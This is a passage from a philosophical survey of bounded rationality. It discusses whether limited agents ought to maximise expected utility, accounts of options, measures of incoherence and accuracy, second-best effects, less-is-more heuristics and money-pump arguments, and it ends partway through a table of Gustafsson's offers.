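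A more ambitious norm would require an agent to maximise expected utility in every choice it ever faces. No limited agent is that reliable, so the argument from "ought implies can" is most convincing against this norm. But this is also where it establishes least, because an agent that need not maximise every time may still be required to maximise whenever it can.

### Acts that an agent may be unable to perform or even try

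One might try to handle the agent's limits by leaving whatever the agent cannot do out of the ranking. The set of options has to be restricted somehow anyway. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that the expected utility formula gives a very high value to the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Nobody ought to bring that about now, because it isn't among anyone's options. If opening the safe isn't an option for the limited agent either, the theory never requires the agent to open it, so the agent needs no excuse for failing to do so.

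Options are surprisingly hard to define. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), Pollock considers a choice between going to a film and staying at home with a book. The film would be more fun, but the only way there is by bus, and there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. The expected utility of going to the film is an average over what might happen *if one goes*, so it leaves out the possibility of being unable to go, even though that possibility matters to the choice.

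The usual solution is to treat *trying* to go as the option, and this often works. Pollock imagines someone who is offered $10 to wiggle their left index finger ten minutes from now, or $100 to wiggle the right one, which is currently paralysed. Trying to move the right finger is the better choice if the paralysis has a more than 10% chance of wearing off by then.

Trying can also be impossible. If you watch a wooden block burn up in an incinerator and someone then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. Your belief that the block is gone rules out trying. If you wrongly thought it had survived and was sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by switching them on. Decisions also come before the acts they concern, if only by seconds, and an agent can lose the ability to try in between. Pollock concludes that there are no acts an agent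 can be certain of being able to perform.

He therefore changes the way of ranking acts. His revised measure for an act A is

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A)]

where P is a probability and EV is the ordinary expected value. The subtraction is there for a reason. Suppose that you will get $10 whatever you do. Act A would bring another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Act B would bring another $1 for certain. If you multiply the totals by the chance of being able to try, A scores 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B scores 11, which favours the wrong act. If you count only what each act *adds*, A scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B scores 1.

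Pollock proves that this measure ranks acts in the same order as the expected values of conditional policies of the form "try A if you can try A, and otherwise do nothing". In the example, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and the policy for B is worth 11. Pollock holds that choosing an ordinary act is the same thing as adopting such a policy.

His measure gives the sensible answer about opening the safe. The limited agent can try to open it by entering some code, but trying is worth −0.999 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should do nothing.

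### Options as decisions

Hedden keeps the ordinary formula and changes the options. He is interested in the "ought" that depends on how an agent takes the world to be. If your friend has a headache and you have good reason to think that your pills are painkillers, then in this sense you ought to hand them over, even if they are in fact rat poison. Hedden wants this "ought" to guide agents, to support criticism of them and to predict what a rational agent will do. He argues that it can do these things only if options meet three conditions:

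- The agent is able to do whatever counts as an option for it.
- The agent believes that it is able to do it.
- Any other agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same option.

His example is a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She could in fact wade across, and that would be best, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can make it. Calling her irrational for turning back would be bizarre, which supports the condition about belief. Twin Jane has a mind exactly like Jane's but could not get across. If only Jane has the option of crossing, the two ought to do different things, though neither can tell which one she is. That supports the condition about agents with the same beliefs and desires.

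The obvious accounts of options each break at least one condition. If options are whatever an agent can do, Jane and Twin Jane have different options. If options are whatever an agent believes it can do, a confident Twin Jane ought to do something impossible. If options are whatever an agent *knows* it can do, a confident Jane who is right and a confident Twin Jane who is wrong have different options despite having the same beliefs.

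Hedden holds that an agent's options are the decisions it can make at that moment. Deciding to cross the creek may therefore be an option, although crossing it is not an option for anyone. The philosopher Michael Bratman, for example, holds that a person can decide to do anything unless they believe they would fail to do it even after deciding to. If so, two people with the same beliefs can make the same decisions, even if the current would stop one of them from crossing.

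Pollock had already considered this idea and rejected it. He says that deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, even though running would not, because by then she would be excited about it. He thinks the consequences of deciding are irrelevant to whether he should run, while Hedden thinks they belong in the calculation. Someone who believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church, but not people who sleep through the alarm, has a good reason not to decide to skip it. Hedden seems to be right. The wife's anger is a real drawback of running as a result of deciding to, and her later excitement also counts in favour of the decision, since the decision may lead to his running.

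A more serious objection is that *no* account of options can meet Hedden's conditions. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, points out that any act, even making a decision, takes time. For any agent at any moment, there could be an exact mental duplicate who is about to be killed by an unseen bus. The duplicate has no time to do anything, so by the condition about ability it has no options. But Hedden also requires agents with the same mental state to have the same options, so it follows that no agent ever has any.

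Hedden had discussed a related case, in which a demon watches a person's brain and will strike them down if they are about to make a certain decision. He replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to people in that situation. Koon answers with a guardian angel. A man with a little money can invest it, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper, and unknown to him, an angel would step in to prevent only the jump. He buys the lottery tickets. We can surely still criticise him for not investing, although he has one option fewer than he thinks. (Hedden later limited his reply to cases where the demon blocks what looks like the best option. Koon replies that a man who can't invest would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.)

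Koon keeps the condition about ability and drops the one about agents with the same mental state. An agent's options then depend partly on the world outside its mind, and the agent can be wrong about what they are. In Koon's account, an option is a complete setting of everything the agent consciously controls, down to single muscles, over a short stretch of time. Koon admits that this gives an agent too many options to list. That is a problem for bounded agents, because an agent that cannot list its options cannot compare them one by one.

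Schwarz has a different worry, that our ordinary descriptions of decisions are too coarse. He borrows an example from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. An expert marksman aims at a distant target and can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. "He decides to shoot" doesn't distinguish between these ways. A precise description of the forces in his joints would, but the marksman has no idea which description fits which way of aiming. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact combination of forces, he would not be irrational for failing to win it, even though that combination is within his power.

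Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's program can give each motor command an internal label that, on its own, carries no information about the world. The robot learns from experience what tends to follow each command, for instance that one moves it left 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it in place. Schwarz suggests treating all rational choice this way, with the labels as options. He concedes that a demon could still make a command unavailable, so he restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions.

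The marksman's prize closely resembles the safe. The limited agent can enter the right code, but it can't tell which of its possible actions would do so. Schwarz considers requiring that an agent be able to become certain of doing something merely by deciding to do it, which would exclude entering the right code. In his example, you choose between two berries without knowing which one is poisonous. You can eat the harmless berry, but you can't become certain that you will just by deciding to.

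"Enter the right code" is not an option for the limited agent, but that may not excuse the agent, because it can still enter 481205. It knows that it can, can decide to, and will be about as sure of having done so as anyone can be of pressing six keys. The decision to enter 481205 passes Hedden's tests, and entering it is one of the movements on Koon's list. The ideal agent has the same options, a million codes or walking away, and ranks 481205 highest, whereas in the berries case it would be no better placed than anyone else.

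The two agents at the safe therefore differ in how they *rank* their options, and no theory of options can remove the limited agent's duty to enter 481205. Removing that duty requires changing the probabilities in the formula, so that the limited agent may use its own probability of one in a million. But the axioms of probability, as decision theorists usually apply them, require an agent to be certain of every mathematical truth.

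Hedden's aim of guiding the agent does not settle which kind of "can" is relevant either. He says the "ought" can guide an agent only if the facts about what the agent ought to do are accessible to it in principle. The code is accessible in principle, since it follows from what the agent already knows. A defender and a critic of the ideal standard could both accept Hedden's demand for guidance but disagree about how much computing time "in principle" allows.

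### Does the principle hold for rationality?

Many philosophers doubt that ought implies can. Southwood, in *“The Thing To Do” Implies “Can”*, describes a common complaint. A man borrows a friend's first edition of Newton's *Principia* and burns it so that he can't give it back. If ought implies can, it is no longer true that he ought to return the book, which seems absurd. An agent that smashed its calculator just before reaching the safe would escape a demand in much the same way.

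Southwood responds by separating the question of what one ought to do, which people settle by forming a belief, from the question of what to do, which they settle by making a decision. Someone can conclude that they ought not to eat a sixth pain au chocolat and still be wondering whether to eat it. An act can be the right answer to "what shall I do?" only if it makes sense to ask whether to do it, and it makes no sense to ask whether to attend a wedding in New Zealand when cyclones have grounded every flight there. Southwood concludes that "the thing to do" implies "can", so returning a burnt book is never the thing to do, no matter who burnt it.

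He leaves open whether everything a person ought to do is also the thing to do. If it is, ought implies can. If it isn't, he suggests, people find "ought implies can" obvious because they confuse it with his own principle.

Another of Southwood's examples helps show which "can" he has in mind. He holds that someone who doesn't play the piano can't correctly ask whether to play Ravel's *Gaspard de la nuit* this evening. Such a person can press any key on the piano but lacks the skill to put the right presses together, which takes both technique and knowledge of what comes next. If that counts as being unable to play Ravel, then the limited agent is unable to enter the right code, even though it can press every key on the safe, and the thing for it to do is to walk away.

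The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood would keep the principle but match each kind of "ought" with its own kind of "can". He applies the rational "ought" only to an agent's beliefs and intentions at a given time and to the reasoning by which it forms or revises them, not to its actions. If he is right, it doesn't matter whether the limited agent can physically press the keys. Nor is it enough that the agent could *intend* to enter 481205, because it could form that intention on a whim. If the agent must be able to reach an intention by sound reasoning in the time available, it can reach the intention to walk away but not the intention to enter 481205. Wedgwood's restriction therefore rules out the easiest defence of the ideal standard, that the agent could have pressed the keys.

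In 1985, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee denied that believers' abilities limit the standards for belief. They gave three examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. In the first, a person cannot form the belief that best fits their evidence. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a mother, Belinda, who can't bring herself to assess the evidence that her son committed a crime. On Feldman and Conee's view, her evidence still justifies believing that he is guilty. The other two examples are a teacher's standard for an A that most students can't reach, and standards of artistic excellence that normal people can't meet in any circumstances.

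According to the encyclopedia, the examples about grades and art are less persuasive than the one about evidence. A teacher may set a standard for an A that this year's class can't reach, but not one that no student could ever reach, such as proving that 0 = 1. The standard seems fair because *somebody* could meet it, and the same goes for art. Paul Thagard's 1982 version of the limit on standards of reasoning likewise refers to what human beings in general can do. On that version Belinda would have no excuse, since other people can assess the evidence against her son. But nobody can compare every possible plan for a week one by one, so the examples about grades and art don't support a standard of full expected-utility maximisation.

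Belinda's case applies better to the limited agent. The agent's evidence supports the belief that the code is 481205 just as firmly as Belinda's supports her son's guilt, whether or not either of them can form the belief. But the encyclopedia expresses doubt that the point extends from belief to action, and the safe gives a reason for that doubt, since one can say that the evidence supports 481205 without implying that an agent with no idea of this should bet a euro on it.

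These examples are easier to understand if we separate evaluating an agent from requiring something of it. An optician who says that a patient has poor eyesight is evaluating the patient against a standard, and it is no objection that the patient cannot see better by trying. An agent that fails to meet a requirement, however, is open to the criticism that it should have acted or reasoned otherwise. Feldman and Conee's examples show at most that evaluations can refer to standards that an agent cannot meet, not that anyone can be required to meet them.

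Hedden applies this distinction to people. In a well-known case, Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, but the professor believes that if they accepted, they would never write it, which would be worse than declining. Hedden says that the professor ought to decide to decline. If weakness of will is a failure of rationality, the professor may still be open to criticism for lacking self-control, but not for making the wrong decision. The criticism might also apply to an earlier self who gave in too often, or to a belief about their own habits that the evidence doesn't support.

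In a later book, which Koon quotes, Hedden says something similar about the time it takes to think. He writes that ideally rational agents would need no time to meet the requirements of rationality, and that we need it because we are "only imperfectly rational, even if blameless for our cognitive limitations". On this view, the limited agent at the safe is not perfectly rational but is not to blame.

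A defender of the ideal standard can avoid the argument from "ought implies can" by using the standard only to evaluate agents and their acts. This means giving up step 1, since the defender no longer claims that limited agents *ought* to maximise in any sense that leaves them open to blame. The standard can still be used to calculate that the limited agent loses €999 by not knowing the digits, which is what it would be worth paying for them. But it also ranks an agent that guesses 481205 by luck highest, above one that walks away. Criticising the guesser requires a standard that it was able to meet. It could have worked out that a one-in-a-million chance of €1,000 isn't worth a euro.

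## Is coming closer to the ideal always an improvement?

A defender of the ideal standard can use it to evaluate limited agents without requiring them to meet it. But if the only grades are "ideal" and "not ideal", every known agent is "not ideal", and someone with one error among thousands of sound beliefs gets the same grade as someone who often contradicts themselves. The usual remedy is to grade agents by how close they come to the ideal. On this view, an agent that can't reach the ideal should get as close to it as it can.

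The philosopher Lyle Zynda defended this answer in 1996 with the example of a machinist turning a cylinder on a lathe. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but the machinist can still use the specification to tell which of two parts is better, and the workshop has a reason to buy a more precise lathe. Zynda thought that, similarly, people who can't have fully coherent beliefs should make them more coherent as their abilities improve, and have a reason to improve those abilities.

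A rounder part is better because it fits the machine and wears less. For the comparison between roundness and coherence to hold, more coherent beliefs must also be better for some purpose, and there must be a way to tell which beliefs are more coherent.

### Measuring the distance from coherence

Suppose someone's credence, or degree of belief, that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7, and their credence that it won't is 0.5. Coherent credences in these two claims add up to 1, but these add up to 1.2.

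One way to measure the fault is by the money it could cost. This person regards €0.70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and €0.50 as a fair price for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. Anyone who buys both at those prices pays €1.20 and gets back exactly €1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how philosophers use such losses to argue for the probability axioms. Larger bets would lose more, so the measure has to divide the loss by the size of the bets.

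The other way is to measure how far the credences are from the nearest coherent ones, which here are 0.6 and 0.4. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compared measures of both kinds, along with a qualitative one based on coherent subsets of the credences. She favoured a particular betting measure and a corresponding distance measure.

To see what the person gains by moving towards coherence, one also needs a measure of accuracy. The Brier score takes the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), squares it and adds up the results, so lower scores are better. The first row below is the original person, and the others are possible revisions:

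| Credence in rain, no rain | Sure loss | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.50 | €0.20 | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| 0.65, 0.45 | €0.10 | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | none | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | none | 0.180 | 0.980 |

Moving incoherent credences halfway to the nearest coherent ones halves the sure loss and improves accuracy however things turn out. Moving them all the way removes the loss and improves accuracy further. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel generalises from results like this to argue that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

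The central theorem, which Staffel proved with Glauber De Bona in 2017, has exact conditions. The measure of inaccuracy must have four properties:

- It is additive: the total is the sum of the scores of the individual credences.
- It is continuous: a tiny change in a credence makes only a tiny change in its score.
- It is strictly proper: an agent with coherent credences expects them to score better than any others.
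- It is convex: the score of an average of two credences is no worse than the average of their scores.

The Brier score has all four. The distance from an agent's credences *c* to some coherent credences *y* must come from the same measure, as the amount by which someone with credences *y* would expect *c* to score worse than *y*. For the Brier score, this is the square of the ordinary distance between *c* and *y* when they are plotted as points on a graph.

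Let *c\** be the coherent credences nearest to the agent's credences *c*. The theorem covers revisions that move the agent some or all of the way along the straight line from *c* to *c\**, giving new credences (1 − λ)*c* + λ*c\** with 0 < λ ≤ 1. Any such revision makes the agent less incoherent, and also more accurate in every possible situation.

Staffel also showed that some nudge towards coherence is certain both to improve accuracy and to reduce exposure to Dutch books. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, accepts this strategy but argues that, although a sure loss proves that the agent's credences are needlessly bad at guiding action, its size is a poor measure of how bad they are. Konek therefore measures both practical value and accuracy with strictly proper scores, and shows that some nudge increases both if the two scores are sufficiently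 similar.

The last row of the table shows why the direction of the move matters. This person became fully coherent by lowering only their credence that it won't rain, so they are no longer vulnerable to a Dutch book. But if it stays dry, they are less accurate than before, with a score of 0.98 instead of 0.74.

Closeness to coherence is an even weaker guide to accuracy when comparing different people. Someone with credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.85 in no rain is closer to coherence than the original person, since the sum is only 1.05. If it rains, though, their score is about 1.36, four times as bad as the original person's. For any set of credences, the distance from coherence equals the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy available to the agent. The original person missed a guaranteed improvement of 0.02, while this one missed only 0.00125. It seems reasonable to count that as a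 fault in the original person, but it is tiny compared with the effect of the weather on their scores.

Boris Babic objects that such comparisons depend too much on luck. An incoherent agent that updates its credences by the usual Bayesian rule can end up closer to coherence or further from it, depending on which evidence it happens to receive.

Another problem is that a limited agent often can't use the theorem to improve its credences, even though the theorem is a good reason to regard some changes as improvements. The distance is zero exactly when the credences are coherent, so calculating it is at least as hard as checking for coherence, the task that Cherniak's computer could not complete. Anyone can find the nearest coherent credences for two claims about rain, but an agent with a few hundred interlocking beliefs may have no way to tell which changes would bring it closer to coherence.

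### When two errors cancel out

In the theorem, every credence changes at once. People usually correct one mistake at a time, which can make things worse. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed how this happens in economics with their 1956 general theory of the second best. An economy reaches its best outcome only if it meets several conditions together. If it can't meet one of them, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. The standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. It limits output to keep prices high, which also limits its pollution. Breaking it up would lower prices but increase pollution.

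The same thing can happen inside a single decision. Suppose an agent faces a 0.1 chance of losing 100, and protection costs 8. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the agent should buy the protection. The agent mistakenly doubles the probability and halves the loss, but it still computes an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10 and correctly buys the protection.

If the agent corrects only the probability, it computes 0.1 × 50 = 5 and declines to pay 8, which leaves it worse off by 2 on average. It will make the same mistake whenever protection costs between 5 and 10. If it corrects only the loss, it makes the opposite mistake. It computes 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it still buys at 8, but it would also pay 15 for protection worth 10. In both cases, the agent has a more accurate picture of its situation than before but makes worse decisions.

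Errors that cancel in this way need not be rare. Someone who learns from experience what to insure finds out whether their purchases were worth the money. That feedback tests the product of the two numbers but not each number separately, so one can become too high as long as the other becomes correspondingly too low.

None of this contradicts Staffel's theorem. The agent's credences can be coherent throughout, at 0.2 and 0.8 before the correction and 0.1 and 0.9 after it. But the ideal standard also requires the agent's probabilities to fit its evidence and its utilities to fit what it stands to lose. *Unsettled Thoughts* has a chapter on approximating an ideal made up of several norms, where coming closer to one norm does not guarantee doing better overall.

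The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo applied the idea of the second best to epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. He distinguishes norms of perfection, which describe how a perfect agent would behave, from norms of compensation, which specify how imperfect agents should make up for their flaws. After adding up a long column of figures, a perfect calculator would be certain of the total and move on, but a fallible person should be less certain and add the column again. A person who copied the perfect calculator's confidence without having its reliability would be closer to the ideal in one respect but would be wrong more often.

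The theory of second best does not show that partial corrections usually do harm. If the agent had doubled the probability but judged the loss correctly, fixing the probability would have been an improvement. So anyone who wants to correct a single error has to know whether another error is offsetting it.

### Accuracy against coherence

David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024) that a limited agent often has to choose between being coherent and being right. His first example is someone buying a car. One crude method is to rank the features by importance, say automatic transmission, then price, then safety, and pick the car that does best on the first feature, using later features only to break ties. This method never produces a cycle of preferences, but the buyer always ends up with the cheapest automatic, even if one that costs $50 more is far safer.

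An obvious repair is to ignore small differences. Suppose that the buyer now disregards price gaps under $1,000 and safety gaps of one star or less, and compares three automatics:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

Between A and B the price gap is only $400, so safety decides and the buyer picks A. Between B and C the gap is $800, so safety decides again and the buyer picks B. But between C and A the gap is $1,200, so price decides and the buyer picks C. The repaired method makes more sensible choices than the crude one, and it also produces a cycle. (In principle, a dealer could exploit the cycle with a money pump, charging the buyer a little for each swap from one car to the next.)

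The buyer could avoid both faults by combining price and safety in a single score. If a star is worth $1,000, A comes first, B second and C third, with no cycle. This is easy with two features, so the example shows a real tradeoff only if we imagine more features than the buyer can weigh. Thorstad replies that it is often infeasible for a bounded agent to consider all the available information, though he doesn't claim that the tradeoff always occurs.

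A more careful rule for forming beliefs can also produce inconsistent ones. To judge which of two cities is larger, people can run through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, and stop at the first clue that separates the two. Psychologists call this rule "take the best". It is quick and often accurate, but one strong clue can outweigh everything else. An agent could guard against that by continuing until one city is two clues ahead. Thorstad shows that an agent following this more careful rule can rank city A above B in size and B above C, but C above A.

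The other source of incoherence he describes is having more than one way to decide. A shopper carefully compares two cereals, picks Mighty Muesli, and then keeps buying it out of habit. Over the months, its boxes shrink and its price rises. Eventually the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to Good Granola, although neither cereal has changed since the week before. A shopper who looked only at quality every week would never switch, and would keep buying what is now the worse product.

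One could object that the shopper changed their mind. The axioms apply to preferences at a single time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reversals over time are not counterexamples to them. Thorstad answers that the usual reasons for a change of mind are missing. The shopper has the same tastes and evidence as last week, and the only difference is that the shopper has deliberated. This description is fair, but whether it counts as incoherence depends on whether last week's habitual purchase expressed a preference at all. The car buyer is a stronger example because the buyer could make all three comparisons in the same minute.

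Thorstad suggests that incoherence tends to come with complex thought. Researchers have found that how a choice is presented can change the answer in bonobos and chimpanzees as well as in humans, which is known as a framing effect. They have found no credible case of incoherence in plants, which have few if any beliefs or preferences that could conflict.

According to Thorstad, accuracy and coherence can conflict even if moving towards coherence is certain to make beliefs more accurate. The theorem compares sets of beliefs, regardless of how the agent came to have them, while the tradeoff concerns the procedures that produce beliefs. Some coherent revision of the buyer's three verdicts is bound to improve on them. But the buyer needs a method that produces such revisions, and the available coherent methods may give worse answers overall.

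According to Thorstad, someone who still thinks that limited agents must be as coherent as possible can respond in three ways. They can say that coherence is one special kind of requirement, and concede that it often isn't what an agent ought to pursue. They can insist on coherence regardless of what an agent loses by it, but then they have to explain why anyone should want to be rational in that sense. Or they can weigh coherence against accuracy, in which case they need to say how much accuracy an agent should give up for it. The last position is the most plausible, but if coherence matters because it makes beliefs more accurate and decisions better, it is hard to see why an agent should give up any accuracy for it.

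Thorstad argues from examples and does not estimate how often real agents face the tradeoff. The examples are enough to refute the idea that a limited agent should always choose its most coherent method.

### When ignoring information improves predictions

The car buyer ignores information to save effort. Sometimes ignoring information makes predictions better even when effort is free. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton gave the best-known account of these "less-is-more" effects in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), using a standard result from statistics:

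expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average. Variance is how much they change depending on which data the method was given. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

Suppose that the average wait at a clinic is 10 minutes, that individual waits have a standard deviation of 6, and that two people are trying to estimate the average. One always answers "12 minutes". This estimate has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 4. The other person takes the average of the waits they have observed. This estimate has no bias, so its expected squared error is just its variance, which is 36 divided by the number of observations. After four observations the error is 9, which is worse than that of the fixed answer. After nine the two errors are equal, and after sixteen the observed average is better,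 with an error of 2.25.

A complicated method with many numbers to estimate can fit almost any pattern, including accidental ones in the data at hand. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing many clues together, averaged over 20 prediction problems. Regression fitted the data it had already seen better, getting about 77% right compared with 75% for take-the-best. On new cases, take-the-best was right about 71% of the time and regression about 68%, although take-the-best looked up only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7.

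Investment is a similar case with more at stake. In Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory, an investor chooses the mix of assets with the best balance of expected return and risk. To apply it to 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. The investor can instead put an equal share of the money into each asset, which requires no estimates.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested the equal split in 2009 against 14 versions of the optimising approach, many of them designed to cope with estimation error. Using seven sets of data on returns, they estimated each model's inputs from a window of past months, tested the resulting portfolio on the following month, and then moved the window forward. No model consistently beat the equal split. On data for sectors of the American stock market, the basic Markowitz portfolio had a Sharpe ratio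 (return above the safe rate, divided by its variability) of about 0.38 with hindsight, but only 0.08 when tested on later months. The equal split had a ratio of 0.19. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the optimising models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

Later researchers disputed how far this counts against optimisation. In 2010, Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington blamed its poor results on estimating expected returns from short, recent periods. When they used longer histories, or even simple but plausible guesses about returns, the optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the original study's design had put the Markowitz approach at a disadvantage, and they found simple active strategies that outperformed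 the equal split even after trading costs. The equal split is therefore a good choice when estimates are poor, but it isn't generally the best way to invest.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a more general criticism in 2018. They proved that take-the-best and a similar rule that counts clues are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior assumptions, while ordinary regression corresponds to very weak ones. In their simulations, assumptions of intermediate strength always did best. They concluded that giving unreliable information less weight is better than ignoring it, at least for an agent that can do the calculation.

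The ideal standard doesn't require an agent to treat rough estimates as exact. An agent with coherent probabilities would take its uncertainty about the estimates into account, and might well split its money equally if it had little data. The less-is-more results show that a limited agent can do worse by imitating the form of the ideal calculation, with all its inputs and weights, when it can't supply the inputs. These results don't replace the standard, because both simple rules won by having better expected results. DeMiguel and colleagues judged the equal split by how well it balanced return against risk, and Gigerenzer and Brighton judged take-the-best by how often it was right.

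### What is the ideal for?

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), Jennifer Carr considers why we should study ideal standards for belief if getting closer to them isn't always an improvement. She defends the study of ideal rationality, which sets human limitations aside, and argues that theories of bounded rationality need a way to determine which limitations excuse an agent. Limited memory and slow processing are supposed to lower the standard an agent must meet, but delusional reasoning, unreliable heuristics and an inflated view of one's own driving are not. Carr thinks there is no privileged place to draw this line. Ideal epistemology avoids the problem because it makes no allowances for any limitation.

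In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) replies that cognitive scientists already draw a suitable distinction between a mind's architecture, which stays the same over time and across tasks, and the beliefs and methods that the architecture makes possible. Working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but forgetting a partner's birthday isn't. Thorstad proposes to hold the architecture fixed when judging an agent, just as we hold a person's strength fixed when we ask which weights they should lift. Nobody can change their architecture at the moment of choice, whereas someone who uses an unreliable heuristic could have used a better one.

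The proposal sorts Carr's examples well, but the reason behind it is less convincing. A deluded person may be as unable to drop the delusion at the moment of choice as to enlarge their memory. If people are excused because they cannot overcome a limitation, some of the limitations on Carr's second list should excuse them too.

Carr also objects that standards for limited agents are conventional, like driving on the left, where a different rule would have worked as well. Her target is the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, who holds that people criticise one another's reasoning to get everyone to use the same reliable rules, so that they can trust what others tell them. Many sets of rules could serve that purpose. Thorstad accepts this as a description of Dogramaci's view but denies that bounded rationality depends on that view. A theory could instead require each agent to use whichever available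 method makes its own beliefs most accurate. People who can think longer and harder would then be held to a higher standard, whatever rules their society had settled on.

Thorstad's positive view depends on distinguishing two meanings of "ideal". For the philosopher Robert Pasnau, an ideal is the most perfect state that beings like us could reach, and we then ask how much of it to expect from ordinary people. Thorstad prefers to start from a standard that applies directly to what an agent does, such as "use the most reliable method you have". The agent's architecture and surroundings then determine what the standard requires.

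He illustrates the difference with a habit called probability matching. Suppose a person's evidence makes it 70% likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30% likely that it is a birch. They should always say "pine", which would be right 70% of the time. Many people instead say "pine" about 70% of the time and "birch" the rest, which makes them right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. This is what one would expect if they recalled a single example and went with it. The most perfect state a human could reach might be to survey everything in memory, and recalling one example is about as far from that as possible. But if recall is slow or time is short, recalling one example may be the best method available.

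Thorstad is inclined to think that there is only one kind of rationality and that it takes cognitive limits into account, but he leaves open the weaker view that ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible ways of judging an agent. A defender of ideal epistemology could accept the weaker view and still find the ideal useful for judging the tree-spotter. More thought can raise the tree-spotter's accuracy from 58% to 70% at most, so if a correct answer is worth €1, the extra thought is worth at most 12 cents.

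## What does a limited agent lose by breaking the axioms?

A dealer could exploit the car buyer's cycle of preferences with a money pump, a series of trades that the buyer wants to make one by one but that together leave the buyer worse off. If incoherence leads to losses like this, even an agent that doesn't value coherence for its own sake has a reason to obey the axioms.

The sure loss on the two rain tickets came from a Dutch book, which tests only an agent's credences. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that Dutch books don't constrain preferences. Someone with coherent probabilities can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Money pumps are the corresponding test for preferences.

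### Paying for what one already has

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to defend all the axioms of expected-utility theory with money pumps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, starts with a new professor in 1955 and three possible contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

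The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because one step in rank matters more to them than $500. But they prefer C to A, because C pays so much more. The professor starts with contract A and bribes the dean $20 to replace it with C. For another $20 the dean replaces C with B, and for a third $20 he replaces B with A. The professor now has the original contract again, is $60 poorer, and would pay for the same three swaps again.

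A professor who knew about all three offers would see this coming. Once they held B, they would pay to get A back, so taking B really means ending up with A and $60 less. They prefer C at a cost of $20, so they would stop there. Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, which works on people who look ahead. The dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the professor accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
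2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. So the opening offer is a choice between B and keeping A for $20. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay. Yet they would have kept A for free if they had refused all three offers. Gustafsson blames the professor's preferences rather than the payment, which makes sense given those preferences.

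The professor might object that "A for $20, when I could have had it free" is a different outcome from "A for $20", and a worse one. Gustafsson answers that if people can distinguish outcomes however they like, any series of choices counts as consistent. He allows a distinction only when it is rational to care about the difference.

### When neither option is better

Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but isn't indifferent between them either. Adding a dollar to one option tests for indifference. A person who is indifferent between two piles of $10 will take the pile that grows to $11. But someone with no preference between the egg and the album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

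Suppose that the owner of the egg swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg minus $10. Neither trade goes against the owner's preferences, but together they waste $10. This is a weak pump, though, because the owner could equally well keep the album. Gustafsson's stronger version has four offers, and assumes that even $20 would not settle the comparison between egg and album:

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses |
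|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, $10 poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, $20 poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, $10 poorer | Egg |

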